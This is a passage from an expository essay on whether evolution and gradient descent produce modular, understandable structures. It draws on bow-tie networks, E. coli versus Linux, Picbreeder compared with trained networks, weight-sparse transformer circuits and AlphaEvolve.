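Each of these candidates lies at a narrow point between many inputs and many outputs. Biologists call this arrangement a bow-tie or an hourglass, and the narrow part its waist. Csete and Doyle described metabolism as a bow-tie in 2004. A bacterium breaks a wide range of nutrients down into about 12 precursor chemicals and builds its other components from them. Converting each of 100 nutrients directly into each of 100 products would take 10,000 conversions, while going through one shared intermediate would take 200.

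Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Bow-Tie Architectures in Biology*, asked when simulated evolution produces a waist. Their networks have several layers of nodes, and each layer affects only the next. A table of numbers, or matrix, gives the strengths of the links between two neighbouring layers. Multiplying all the matrices gives the network's overall effect on its inputs. The task is also a matrix, G, which lists how much each input should contribute to each output. A network's fitness is

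F = −‖A(L) … A(2) A(1) − G‖

where A(1) to A(L) are the network's matrices and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences. The highest possible fitness is 0.

A small made-up task shows what matters about G. Suppose that a cell takes in amounts s₁, s₂ and s₃ of three sugars and should make three products in these amounts:

v₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ + 3s₃
v₂ = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + 6s₃
v₃ = 6s₁ + 3s₂ + 9s₃

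The second row is twice the first, and the third is three times the first, so G has only one independent row, which means its rank is 1. A single middle node can therefore do the whole task. It computes u = 2s₁ + s₂ + 3s₃, and the products are then u, 2u and 3u. This takes six links, while a network with three fully connected middle nodes has 18.

If the third product were s₁ + s₂ + s₃ instead, no multiple of u would give it. The rank would be 2, and the network would need at least two middle nodes. In general, a layer with k working nodes passes on only k numbers, so every layer needs at least as many working nodes as the rank of the task. If the rank is as high as the number of inputs and outputs, the network cannot have a waist.

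A low rank makes a waist possible but not likely, because wide solutions vastly outnumber narrow ones, just as tangled networks outnumbered modular ones in Friedlander and colleagues' earlier work. As in that work, the narrower result depends on how mutations work. Multiplicative mutations let unnecessary links fade, and a middle node that loses all its links drops out. The middle layers narrow most because the task requires the nodes at both ends.

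They tested this with five layers of six nodes. When mutations multiplied link strengths, the narrowest layer had exactly as many working nodes as the task's rank in about 80% of runs. When mutations added to link strengths, the middle layer was wider than the rank in at least 94% of runs. Tasks with full rank never produced a waist. But waists did evolve when they altered a lower-rank task by about 1%, which technically gives it full rank.

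In a non-linear version, networks received a two-by-two-pixel image and had to report four things: whether the left column contained a black pixel, whether the right column did, whether both did, and whether either did. The first two answers determine the others. A layer with only two working nodes evolved in 75% of runs with multiplicative mutations and 45% of runs with additive ones.

Later work gives the task a smaller role. Itoh, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the evolution of bow-tie architecture in signaling networks*, reproduced the earlier results when evolution started from very weak links. In those runs, waists appeared early regardless of the task's rank, which determined only whether they lasted. When evolution started from strong links, the networks usually didn't form a waist even if the rank was low.

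Itoh and colleagues explain the early waist with an equation. While all the links are weak, a node's total outgoing strength R and total incoming strength I both grow at a rate proportional to R × I. If the two are about equal, R grows in proportion to its own square, and the time it takes to become large is inversely proportional to its starting value. A node that starts twice as strong as the others therefore becomes large in half the time. Once it handles most of the task, the pressure on the others to grow weakens. The waist is thus a side effect of unequal growth, and other nodes catch up later if the task needs them. Itoh and colleagues think that weak links may resemble the earliest stage of evolution, when molecules hardly interacted. They left out metabolic networks because the conservation of matter makes those harder to model.

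### Why a waist might stay the same

Once many processes depend on a waist, most changes to it do harm. A mutation that changed the meaning of one triplet in the genetic code would alter thousands of proteins. Friedlander and colleagues report that when a simulated network grows but the rank of its task does not increase, the nodes in its waist usually stay in place. They predict that such nodes are among the oldest parts of real networks. Itoh and colleagues mention G proteins, which pass on signals from a huge variety of receptors and have changed little in a very long time.

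So evolution can produce stable interfaces without selecting for them directly. This explains why a 1960s account of the genetic code is still accurate for nearly every organism. Stable interfaces also make a network easier to understand, because people can start with a few intermediates instead of hundreds of inputs and outputs.

But a narrow waist doesn't guarantee that each intermediate has a simple meaning. Suppose the outputs of a rank-2 linear task depend only on the total signal from the left, L, and the total from the right, R. The two nodes in the waist could carry L and R, but they could also carry L + R and L − R, or 3L + R and L + 2R, because the next layer can recover L and R from any of these pairs. Selection on the final output doesn't favour the pair that is easiest to describe. Multiplicative mutations would tend to favour L and R, because that pair needs the fewest links.

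### *E. coli* and Linux

*Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2010) compares an evolved network, the regulatory network of *E. coli*, with an engineered one, the "call graph" of the widely used operating system Linux. Links in the regulatory network run from a gene to each gene it controls, and links in the call graph run from a function, a small piece of program, to each function it calls. The call graph contained 12,391 functions, according to National Geographic's *Linux Versus E. coli*.

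Both networks have a top level that controls others, a middle level that controls others and is itself controlled, and a bottom level of "workhorses" that are only controlled. The *E. coli* network is a pyramid, with a few regulators at the top and many workhorses below. Live Science's *Life-Like Computers Would Crash Less, Study Shows* reports that only 10% of the bacterium's genes are in the upper two levels, compared with nearly 80% of Linux's functions. A more recent map of the *E. coli* network, in *Feedbacks from the metabolic network to the genetic network reveal regulatory modules*, has a similar shape, with 248 regulators among 3,277 genes.

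Linux is top-heavy because programmers reuse code. Many high-level functions call the same small set of generic ones at the bottom, so the functional modules overlap heavily. *E. coli*'s modules are relatively independent. Its most connected genes are regulators near the top, which have changed little because a random mutation in one can disturb many targets. Linux's most connected functions are the generic ones, which have changed quickly. *Comparing genomes to computer operating systems* attributes the rapid change to constant fine-tuning by designers. A programmer can change the inside of a generic function while keeping its interface. They can also change the interface and then correct every function that uses it, which evolution has no way to coordinate.

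However, a link in the call graph shows that one function uses another, whereas a link in the regulatory network shows only that one gene controls another's activity. Nearly every process in *E. coli* uses ATP, and every protein comes from a ribosome, but the regulatory network doesn't include this reuse. The comparison therefore shows that the bacterium's control system reuses workhorses little, but in their chemistry, cells may reuse parts as much as Linux does.

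A second comparison makes software and gene networks look more alike, partly because it matches their parts the other way round. In *Comparing genomes*, a regulator corresponds to a function that calls others. *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network* (Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela, 2020) matches regulators to packages, which are whole pieces of software, that other packages depend on. It covers 14 releases of Debian, a version of Linux. The networks' modularity scores are similar, about 0.7 for the latest Debian release and between 0.55 and 0.8 for the gene networks of five microbes.

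The main difference Villegas and colleagues found was again in reuse. Over 85% of genes in the microbes control no other gene. In the earliest Debian releases, about 80% of packages had no other package depending on them, but this share fell as programmers reused more code. Even so, modularity rose from about 0.5 over the last six releases. Villegas and colleagues suggest that most reuse happens within modules, which would explain how reuse and modularity could both increase.

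The most interesting result for Flint's argument is that Linux's functional modules overlap more than those of *E. coli*. Yet Linux is much easier for programmers to understand and modify than the bacterium is for biologists. Separation is therefore not the main reason Linux is easier to understand. Programmers have names for its functions, descriptions of what each expects and returns, and other programmers to ask.

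### A radio and a microprocessor

Biologists have no documentation for the systems they study. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, imagined how his colleagues would repair a broken transistor radio. They would buy a large supply of identical working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time to see what happens. Different laboratories would identify different "most important" components and argue until somebody found that a switch between wavebands determines which of those components the radio needs.

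These biologists can repair a radio with a burnt-out part, but their catalogue doesn't help if several adjustable parts have drifted out of tune, because those parts look normal and are connected correctly. Lazebnik thought an engineer would succeed because engineers have a precise, quantitative language for circuits, while biologists mostly draw arrows between names.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a real version of the thought experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated a 1970s chip used in several early home computers and game consoles. It has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain whose behaviours were three video games, and applied standard neuroscience methods to it.

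In one test, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Slightly under half of the transistors made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors perform elementary steps that any program might need, such as part of an addition, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that they were specialised for that game. The activity of some transistors also matched the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their function was unrelated to brightness. Other methods detected real features, including the chip's clock, but none recovered the textbook division of the chip into parts.

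The experiment wasn't entirely fair to neuroscience. A game uses much of the chip, so checking whether it starts is a crude test, and short programs that each did one thing might have revealed more. Brains also survive the loss of single cells much better than this chip survives the loss of single transistors. Even so, standard analysis didn't find the simple and accurate account that exists at every level of this modular, human-designed chip.

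This weakens Flint's example of trees. Botanists may have made slow progress because there is no simple account of how trees work inside, or because their methods would have missed it. We can't tell which from the slow progress alone. The genetic code did have a simple account, and biologists found it quickly. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first triplet in 1961, and the table was essentially complete by 1966. That success makes it somewhat more likely that the parts of a tree that still puzzle botanists have no equally short description.

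### Working because of a story

Christiano distinguished between artefacts that work because of their story, as in design, and those that work because of their evaluation, as in search, but he acknowledged that the line is blurry. Most artefacts work partly for both reasons, since people design something, test it and fix it a few times. Others work because they resemble things that worked before.

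Flint was not sure that a story has to play any causal role. A manual doesn't make an air conditioner run, and somebody may have written it after building the machine, but it is still useful if it truthfully describes how the machine works. Christiano's distinction matters more if someone searches for an artefact and a story together. Christiano thought the story would still not be the reason the artefact worked. Flint agreed that this kind of search wouldn't help, because a search process that doesn't understand what it builds has no basis for judging whether a story about it is true.

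Engineers keep the description of an artefact true by changing the artefact. If a sorting module returns a list in the wrong order, programmers fix the module, so the description usually remains accurate in the next version. When a cell does something the textbook rules out, biologists have to change the textbook, because nothing in evolution keeps a description true unless the organism depends on the behaviour it describes. The genetic code meets this condition because so many processes need it to stay as it is. Constructive neutral evolution also makes parts indispensable, but often only to one neighbouring part, and that kind of dependence doesn't create an interface that other parts can use.

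Evolution has a rough equivalent of factorisation. Calcott compares rearranging code to neutral mutations, which leave the phenotype unchanged but can make later improvements easier to reach. However, a programmer is aiming for a tidier arrangement, while neutral mutations can make a genotype tidier or messier.

### Modularity plus stories

Modules alone don't make a system understandable, as Flint's formula "comprehensibility equals modularity plus stories" implies. The microprocessor is especially good evidence for this, since people can understand the chip with its documentation but are baffled by it without. But whether a short, accurate story exists depends on the module's interface, so the two terms are less independent than the formula suggests. A biologist can describe the genetic code in a page because a cell's other parts interact with it in a few fixed ways. A module that affects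 its surroundings in 50 different ways, each depending on conditions, may have no description much shorter than a list of those effects.

The formula also leaves out familiarity. The commenter who imagined Newton with a pile of smartphones listed three things that help people understand an artefact: documentation, separate subsystems and similarity to earlier designs. Flint's answer dealt mainly with documentation, though he admitted that similarity was a good point. An engineer who has seen last year's smartphone already knows what most of the parts in a new one are.

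A fish's pectoral fin and a dolphin's flipper do similar jobs, but their internal parts differ. The fin consists mainly of thin parallel rays attached to a base inside the body. The flipper contains an upper arm, a forearm and fingers, because the dolphin's ancestors walked on land. Someone who knew only that both animals need to steer could predict that each would have a separate limb for steering, but not what the limb's parts would be.

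An anatomist who had studied only horses and bats would recognise every major bone in a flipper, although these animals all use their forelimbs differently. Evolution mostly modifies what already exists, so an account of one species is often a good starting point for understanding its relatives. Accounts of evolved parts often carry over better between relatives than between unrelated species whose parts do the same job.

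## Do neural networks trained by gradient descent come out modular?

The commenter who objected to Flint predicted that deep learning would build fairly modular minds, whereas Flint's argument implies that training will make even a modular network tangled. These predictions are easier to test than claims about evolution because researchers can read every number inside a trained network and repeat the training with one condition changed.

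Unlike evolution, gradient descent calculates its changes instead of trying them at random. It also involves no sex, gene duplication or development from a genome, so it has no direct counterpart to several mechanisms that may make organisms modular.

One step of gradient descent changes a weight w (one of the network's adjustable numbers) to

w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is a small positive number. The step adds to the weight instead of multiplying it, and additive mutations generally led to tangled networks in simulated evolution. Friedlander and colleagues' network with two links that must add up to 1 shows why gradient descent might do the same. Suppose the links start at 0.3 and −0.1. Both have the same effect on the error, so training raises them equally and stops at 0.7 and 0.3. Neither link fades.

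Many training recipes include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. It resembles a connection cost, but it can favour keeping two weak links over one strong one. Two links of weight 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, while a single link of weight 1 has a penalty of 1. The effect of weight decay in deeper networks is harder to predict.

### Clues from 2020 and 2021

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues examined a network that recognises images and found small groups of connected neurons whose functions they could describe, which they called circuits. One neuron responded to cars, and its strongest inputs came from neurons that detected windows and wheels. But the next layer spread the signal for cars over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Another neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

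In 2021 Daniel Filan and colleagues looked for clusters in the weights of neural networks. Trained networks usually divided into clusters more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than random networks with the same distribution of weights. This is evidence of structural modules, though it doesn't show what the clusters do.

Róbert Csordás and colleagues studied function in the same year by searching for the weights that a network needed for one sub-task and switching off the rest. The networks tended to use different weights for different sub-tasks. But when the same sub-task appeared in two places, they also tended to use separate weights for each instead of reusing one solution.

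### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that such duplication may be widespread. It compares networks trained by gradient descent to draw certain pictures with networks that evolved on the website Picbreeder to draw the same pictures.

Picbreeder's users saw 15 images at a time and chose which ones should have offspring. Each image had its own small network, which took a pixel's position and returned its colour. The program mutated the networks of the chosen images, occasionally adding neurons and links. Users could publish images for others to continue from, so most images had a long ancestry that nobody had planned.

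These networks are unusually easy to inspect. Their inputs are positions on a grid, so researchers can draw any neuron's response to every possible input as a picture.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged an evolved network that draws a skull into standard layers without altering what it computed. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull. The two skulls look identical, but the images produced by the neurons inside each network differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' images are an irregular patchwork, and the two sides match only at the output.

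The researchers also changed one weight at a time and watched the image. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained network that draws the skull, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions.

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved representation unified, because it encodes a regularity such as symmetry once, and factored, because it keeps independent features separate. They call the trained representation fractured and entangled. Like Flint, they compare the messy version to spaghetti code.

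They attribute much of the difference to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a skull. An early neuron computed a bell-shaped function of the horizontal position x, which has the same value at x and −x, so any later features built on it alone were automatically symmetrical. Gradient descent optimised directly for the skull image and could fit the two sides separately.

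### Why the skull is hard to interpret

The comparison shows convincingly that networks can produce the same output with very different internal structures. It is weaker evidence about gradient descent, because evolution and training differed in many ways. Evolution could start with a small network and add neurons, while training used a fixed set of layers. The researchers also tried gradient descent on the skull network's original, sparser wiring, but it got stuck and failed to reproduce the skull image.

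People also took part in the evolutionary search. They judged only the images, but they may have preferred symmetrical pictures and families of pictures that varied in interesting ways. This is very different from selection on a fixed score, which Flint had in mind. Earlier work by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley suggests that the difference matters. When they used the same evolutionary algorithm to copy Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals. The contrast may therefore have more to do with whether the goal is open-ended or fixed than with whether the search uses evolution or gradient descent.

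The evidence also covers only three images, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, and the researchers judged the networks' organisation by eye. They chose which weight changes to show in the paper, though they published all of them. Because a feature can be a combination of neurons instead of a single neuron, they also considered whether the trained network might be well organised in another coordinate system. One standard way of recombining the neurons made the pictures slightly tidier, but changing weights in random combinations still produced distortions. These results make hidden order less likely but don't rule it out.

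Training on a single skull image also does little to make a network learn symmetry. The network was trained on every pixel it would have to draw, so learning the two halves separately had no disadvantage. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might force a network to learn a unified representation, but they did not test this.

The evidence cited here about language models is mostly indirect. GPT-3, from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned a single method for adding, or it may just have had enough practice with each kind of object, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

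Another example from Kumar and colleagues could support either side. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a version of the language model Claude added 36 and 59, and found one pathway that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. Kumar and colleagues count the rough estimate as an inelegant heuristic. Schools don't teach this method, but the two pathways have separate, describable jobs, so they are also a fair example of functional modules.

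### Tidier networks from gradient descent

Changing the score can make gradient descent produce tidier networks. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first network's neurons. They rewarded the first network both for doing its task and for having activity that the second could reconstruct. This favours regular patterns, which are easier to compress. On Picbreeder's butterfly, the neurons' pictures matched the butterfly's structure better than those from ordinary training.

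They also tested the method on division in a form of arithmetic where numbers wrap round after 96, as hours do after 12. With ordinary training and weight decay, one network learned the examples it had seen in under 1,000 steps, but answered almost none of the others correctly until tens of thousands of steps later, reaching 99% accuracy on them after about 79,000. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. Rewarding compressible activity cut the typical delay to about a twelfth as many steps, not counting the work of training the second network.

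The ordinary run is also evidence against a simple reading of the skull. Its neurons gradually developed highly regular patterns even though training didn't reward compressibility. Gradient descent with weight decay can therefore find an orderly solution by itself, at least when the task follows a simple rule.

A tidy representation also affects how a network learns later. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied networks that compute y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. They built some by hand so that a single weight set the slope of both sides, and trained others in the usual way. They then trained each network on examples from the right side only, switching many times between a slightly different slope and the original one.

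The left side of the hand-built networks was damaged much less, because changing the shared slope moved both sides together and changing it back restored both. Picbreeder's networks also forgot less than trained copies of them. But the advantage held only when the new task suited the representation, and too large a change in slope could break the symmetry of even a hand-built network.

The benefit here comes from coordinated change, which fits Altenberg's argument about matching the available changes to the ones required. If the two sides could only change separately, they would have been isolated from each other, but the network would have had to learn the new slope twice. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote both the study with Kumar and the one with Sheppard, so the three studies are not independent confirmations.

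### Built-in modules without separate jobs

Engineers could also divide a network into modules before training and hope that each learns a different task. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this with two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module received a different handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and the other even. Ideally, each module would recognise its own digit and send the other module only the information that it was odd or even.

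The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. Because each module was fully connected inside, the modularity score was

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when there are no connections between modules. They measured specialisation by checking how well another network could read each digit from each module's activity, how much damage it did to remove a module, and how much each module's activity depended on its own digit.

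By all three measures, specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only near the maximum. The formula for Q helps explain this, because Q can be high while many connections between the modules remain. If a tenth of the possible connections between them exist, Q is about 0.41. Two modules of 25 neurons have 625 possible connections in each direction, so a tenth is about 62, far more than the network needs to exchange one fact about each digit. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), which describes an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, found that two of its three measures started rising only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained.

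The modules specialised more when each received its own input and when the two digits were unrelated. If the digits were usually the same, one could be predicted from the other, so dividing the work had less benefit. When both modules received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both digits alone.

The researchers built the modules into these tiny networks, so the results do not show how often training creates modules. They do show that clusters in a network's weights, such as those Filan and colleagues found, are not enough to establish that the network has separate functions. A low Q does not rule out separate functions either, as the evolved networks of Mengistu and colleagues showed.

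*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports a similar gap between structure and function in standard networks. Forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles. Rewarding the network for using only a few modules on each input, and different modules on different inputs, made the modules specialise in different classes of input with little loss of accuracy. The modules specialised because of this added reward, which ordinary training objectives don't include.

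Some large language models use a related design called a mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this could keep unrelated skills apart, but that several sub-networks might each have to learn the same principle.

### When separate neurons are cheaper

An ordinary score may not favour modules, but under some constraints a modular solution can use the least energy. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when this happens in a simple network. The network has to encode several variables, which they call sources, so that it can recover all of them. Its neurons' activity can't be negative, just as a nerve cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second. It also has to minimise its energy, defined as the average squared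 activity plus a penalty on the squared weights.

Suppose there are two sources, x and y, that each range from −1 to 1, average 0 and are uncorrelated. Two separate neurons can encode them as x + 1 and y + 1, where adding 1 keeps the activity from going negative. A mixed neuron would encode x + y + b, where b is just large enough to do the same. The average squared activities are

separate: var(x) + var(y) + 1 + 1
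mixed: var(x) + var(y) + b²

where var is the variance, a measure of how much a source varies. The separate neurons are therefore cheaper if b² is more than 2.

If x and y are sometimes both −1, b has to be 2, so b² is 4 and separate neurons are better. If x + y never falls below −1.2, b can be 1.2, which lowers b² to 1.44 and makes mixing better. A single mixed neuron can't recover both sources, but the same comparison applies to each neuron in a larger network.

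In general, sources separate if every combination of their extreme values can occur, so that a plot of one against the other has points at all four corners of a rectangle. The exact condition is slightly weaker. The best representation is fully modular if and only if a rubber band stretched around all the points in the plot would enclose a certain ellipse, which depends on the sources' ranges and correlations. In the example, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, so the best representation stays modular if a corner is trimmed slightly, but mixes the sources if the trimming cuts into the circle.

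Correlated sources can therefore still separate if all the extreme combinations occur. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' datasets, removing a single point changed the best representation from modular to mixed. This assumes the network must recover every source perfectly. If it can make small errors, it tends to ignore very rare combinations.

Similar patterns appeared in more realistic networks. One network saw a grid with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. It encoded the two answers in separate neurons when all combinations occurred, but mixed them as researchers removed combinations at the corners. Removing the diagonal did not cause mixing, even though it took out more of the data. Without the limits on activity and energy, the network didn't separate the answers even when they were independent.

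The theory may also explain why neurons that track an animal's position responded only to position in one experiment but also to rewards in another. In the second experiment, rewards appeared only in fixed places, so many combinations of position and reward never occurred. Simulated networks stayed modular as long as some of their rooms had randomly placed rewards, and mixed position and reward in the same neurons when none did.

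Dorrell and colleagues thus offer an answer to Flint's question. A search may separate variables because that is the most efficient way to encode them, a reason that has nothing to do with understanding. As in the other results about separable tasks, their condition depends on how the parts of the environment combine.

It is less clear how far this applies to large AI systems. Many networks have non-negative activity and weight decay, but in this theory the advantage of separation comes from penalising activity, which most training doesn't do. The proof also assumes more neurons than sources, but a language model may have to represent far more concepts than it has neurons.

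### More concepts than neurons

Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 how a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the pairs of values (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value is 1 if only the first concept is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, so the next layer can detect the first concept by treating negative values as zero. Errors arise only when concepts occur together. If the first two are both present, the first neuron's value is 0.5 instead of 1.

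This arrangement, called superposition, saves neurons if most concepts are usually absent. It also makes one neuron help represent several concepts, as in Olah's image network. Tangling may therefore be useful to the network, whereas Flint's argument requires only that nothing prevents tangling.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made superposition harder by removing most of the connections. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

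They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they held the rest of the network at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code about equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

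One of the circuits for closing quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another identifies which kind it is. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

A description of a model's circuit can predict surprising mistakes, as in the case of a circuit for closing brackets. The model had to decide whether a list needed one closing bracket or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and checked whether the average was above a threshold. As a made-up illustration, two opening brackets in a text of ten symbols give an average of 0.2, one gives 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the text with two brackets grows to 20 symbols, its average falls to 0.1, so we would expect the model to close only one by mistake.

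Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and found it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same error. This is close to what Flint wanted from a story, because the researchers learned about a dangerous input by examining the parts rather than waiting for a failure.

But making a model of a given size sparser made it worse at predicting code, and sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of comparable ability. Making the models larger improved both their performance and the simplicity of their circuits, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. Flint's point is that search will pass over an understandable candidate if a tangled one scores better, and these results give a rough idea of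 how large the tangled one's advantage is.

The circuits were also among the easiest to understand. The researchers chose three for close study because they looked simple, and each took about a day's work. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things. Limiting the number of connections made circuits more separable, much as penalising connections did in simulated evolution, but some overlap remained.

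*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the OpenAI model could be explained individually. This was not true of an ordinary dense language model used for comparison. In dense models, one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

### Taking ordinary networks apart

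Most people use dense models, so a method for finding parts in existing networks would be more useful than one that requires new networks. Gao and colleagues worked towards such a method by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their neurons. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They describe these results as preliminary.

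Other researchers try to split the dense weights themselves into simpler pieces. A small example shows why this might work. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

first output = 3x + y
second output = x + 3y

A layer that takes inputs x and y and outputs 3x + y and x + 3y has no modules in its wiring, because every input affects every output. But the layer is the sum of two simpler operations. One adds 2(x + y) to both outputs, and the other adds x − y to the first output and subtracts it from the second. When x and y are equal, the second operation does nothing. If one task uses only the sum of the inputs and another only the difference, the layer has two functional parts that a diagram of its connections would not show.

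In 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues developed methods that look for such pieces automatically. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and any given input should need only a few of them. The methods recovered the known parts of small networks that the researchers had built as tests. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also breaks weights into parts to find circuits. However, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* still treats a readable set of parts for dense models as yet to be found.

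Successfully decomposing a large model would weaken the case that gradient descent produces tangled networks, because the apparent tangle would partly reflect the way people draw them. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because a method can miss modules that exist, as standard methods did when they failed to recover the known parts of a microprocessor.

### Programs written by a language model

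Some recent search systems produce ordinary computer programs with named functions and comments, which looks like strong evidence that search can factorise. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is a well-known example. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic way to score it. A language model proposes changes, the system scores the results, and the model draws on the better programs to propose further changes.

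This is search in Flint's sense, since the score determines what survives. But it is a poor test of whether search needs or produces modules, because the proposals come from a model trained on human code. Programmers had already divided that code into functions, chosen the names and built the libraries. A language model tends to propose neat functions because they are common in its training data, just as it tends to write grammatical sentences. The starting program may also contain modules that a person designed.

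AlphaEvolve's proposals are thus even more biased towards tidy structures than mutations are towards simple phenotypes, and their bias comes from people. A better test would compare the programs that survive selection with equally long proposals from the language model that fail. If the survivors were consistently more modular, selection might be contributing to the modularity.

The comments in such programs are not reliable stories either. The system scores what a program does, so a false comment survives as easily as a true one. Flint made a similar point in a discussion with Christiano about searching for an artefact and its story together. Plausible explanations written by a language model still need to be checked.
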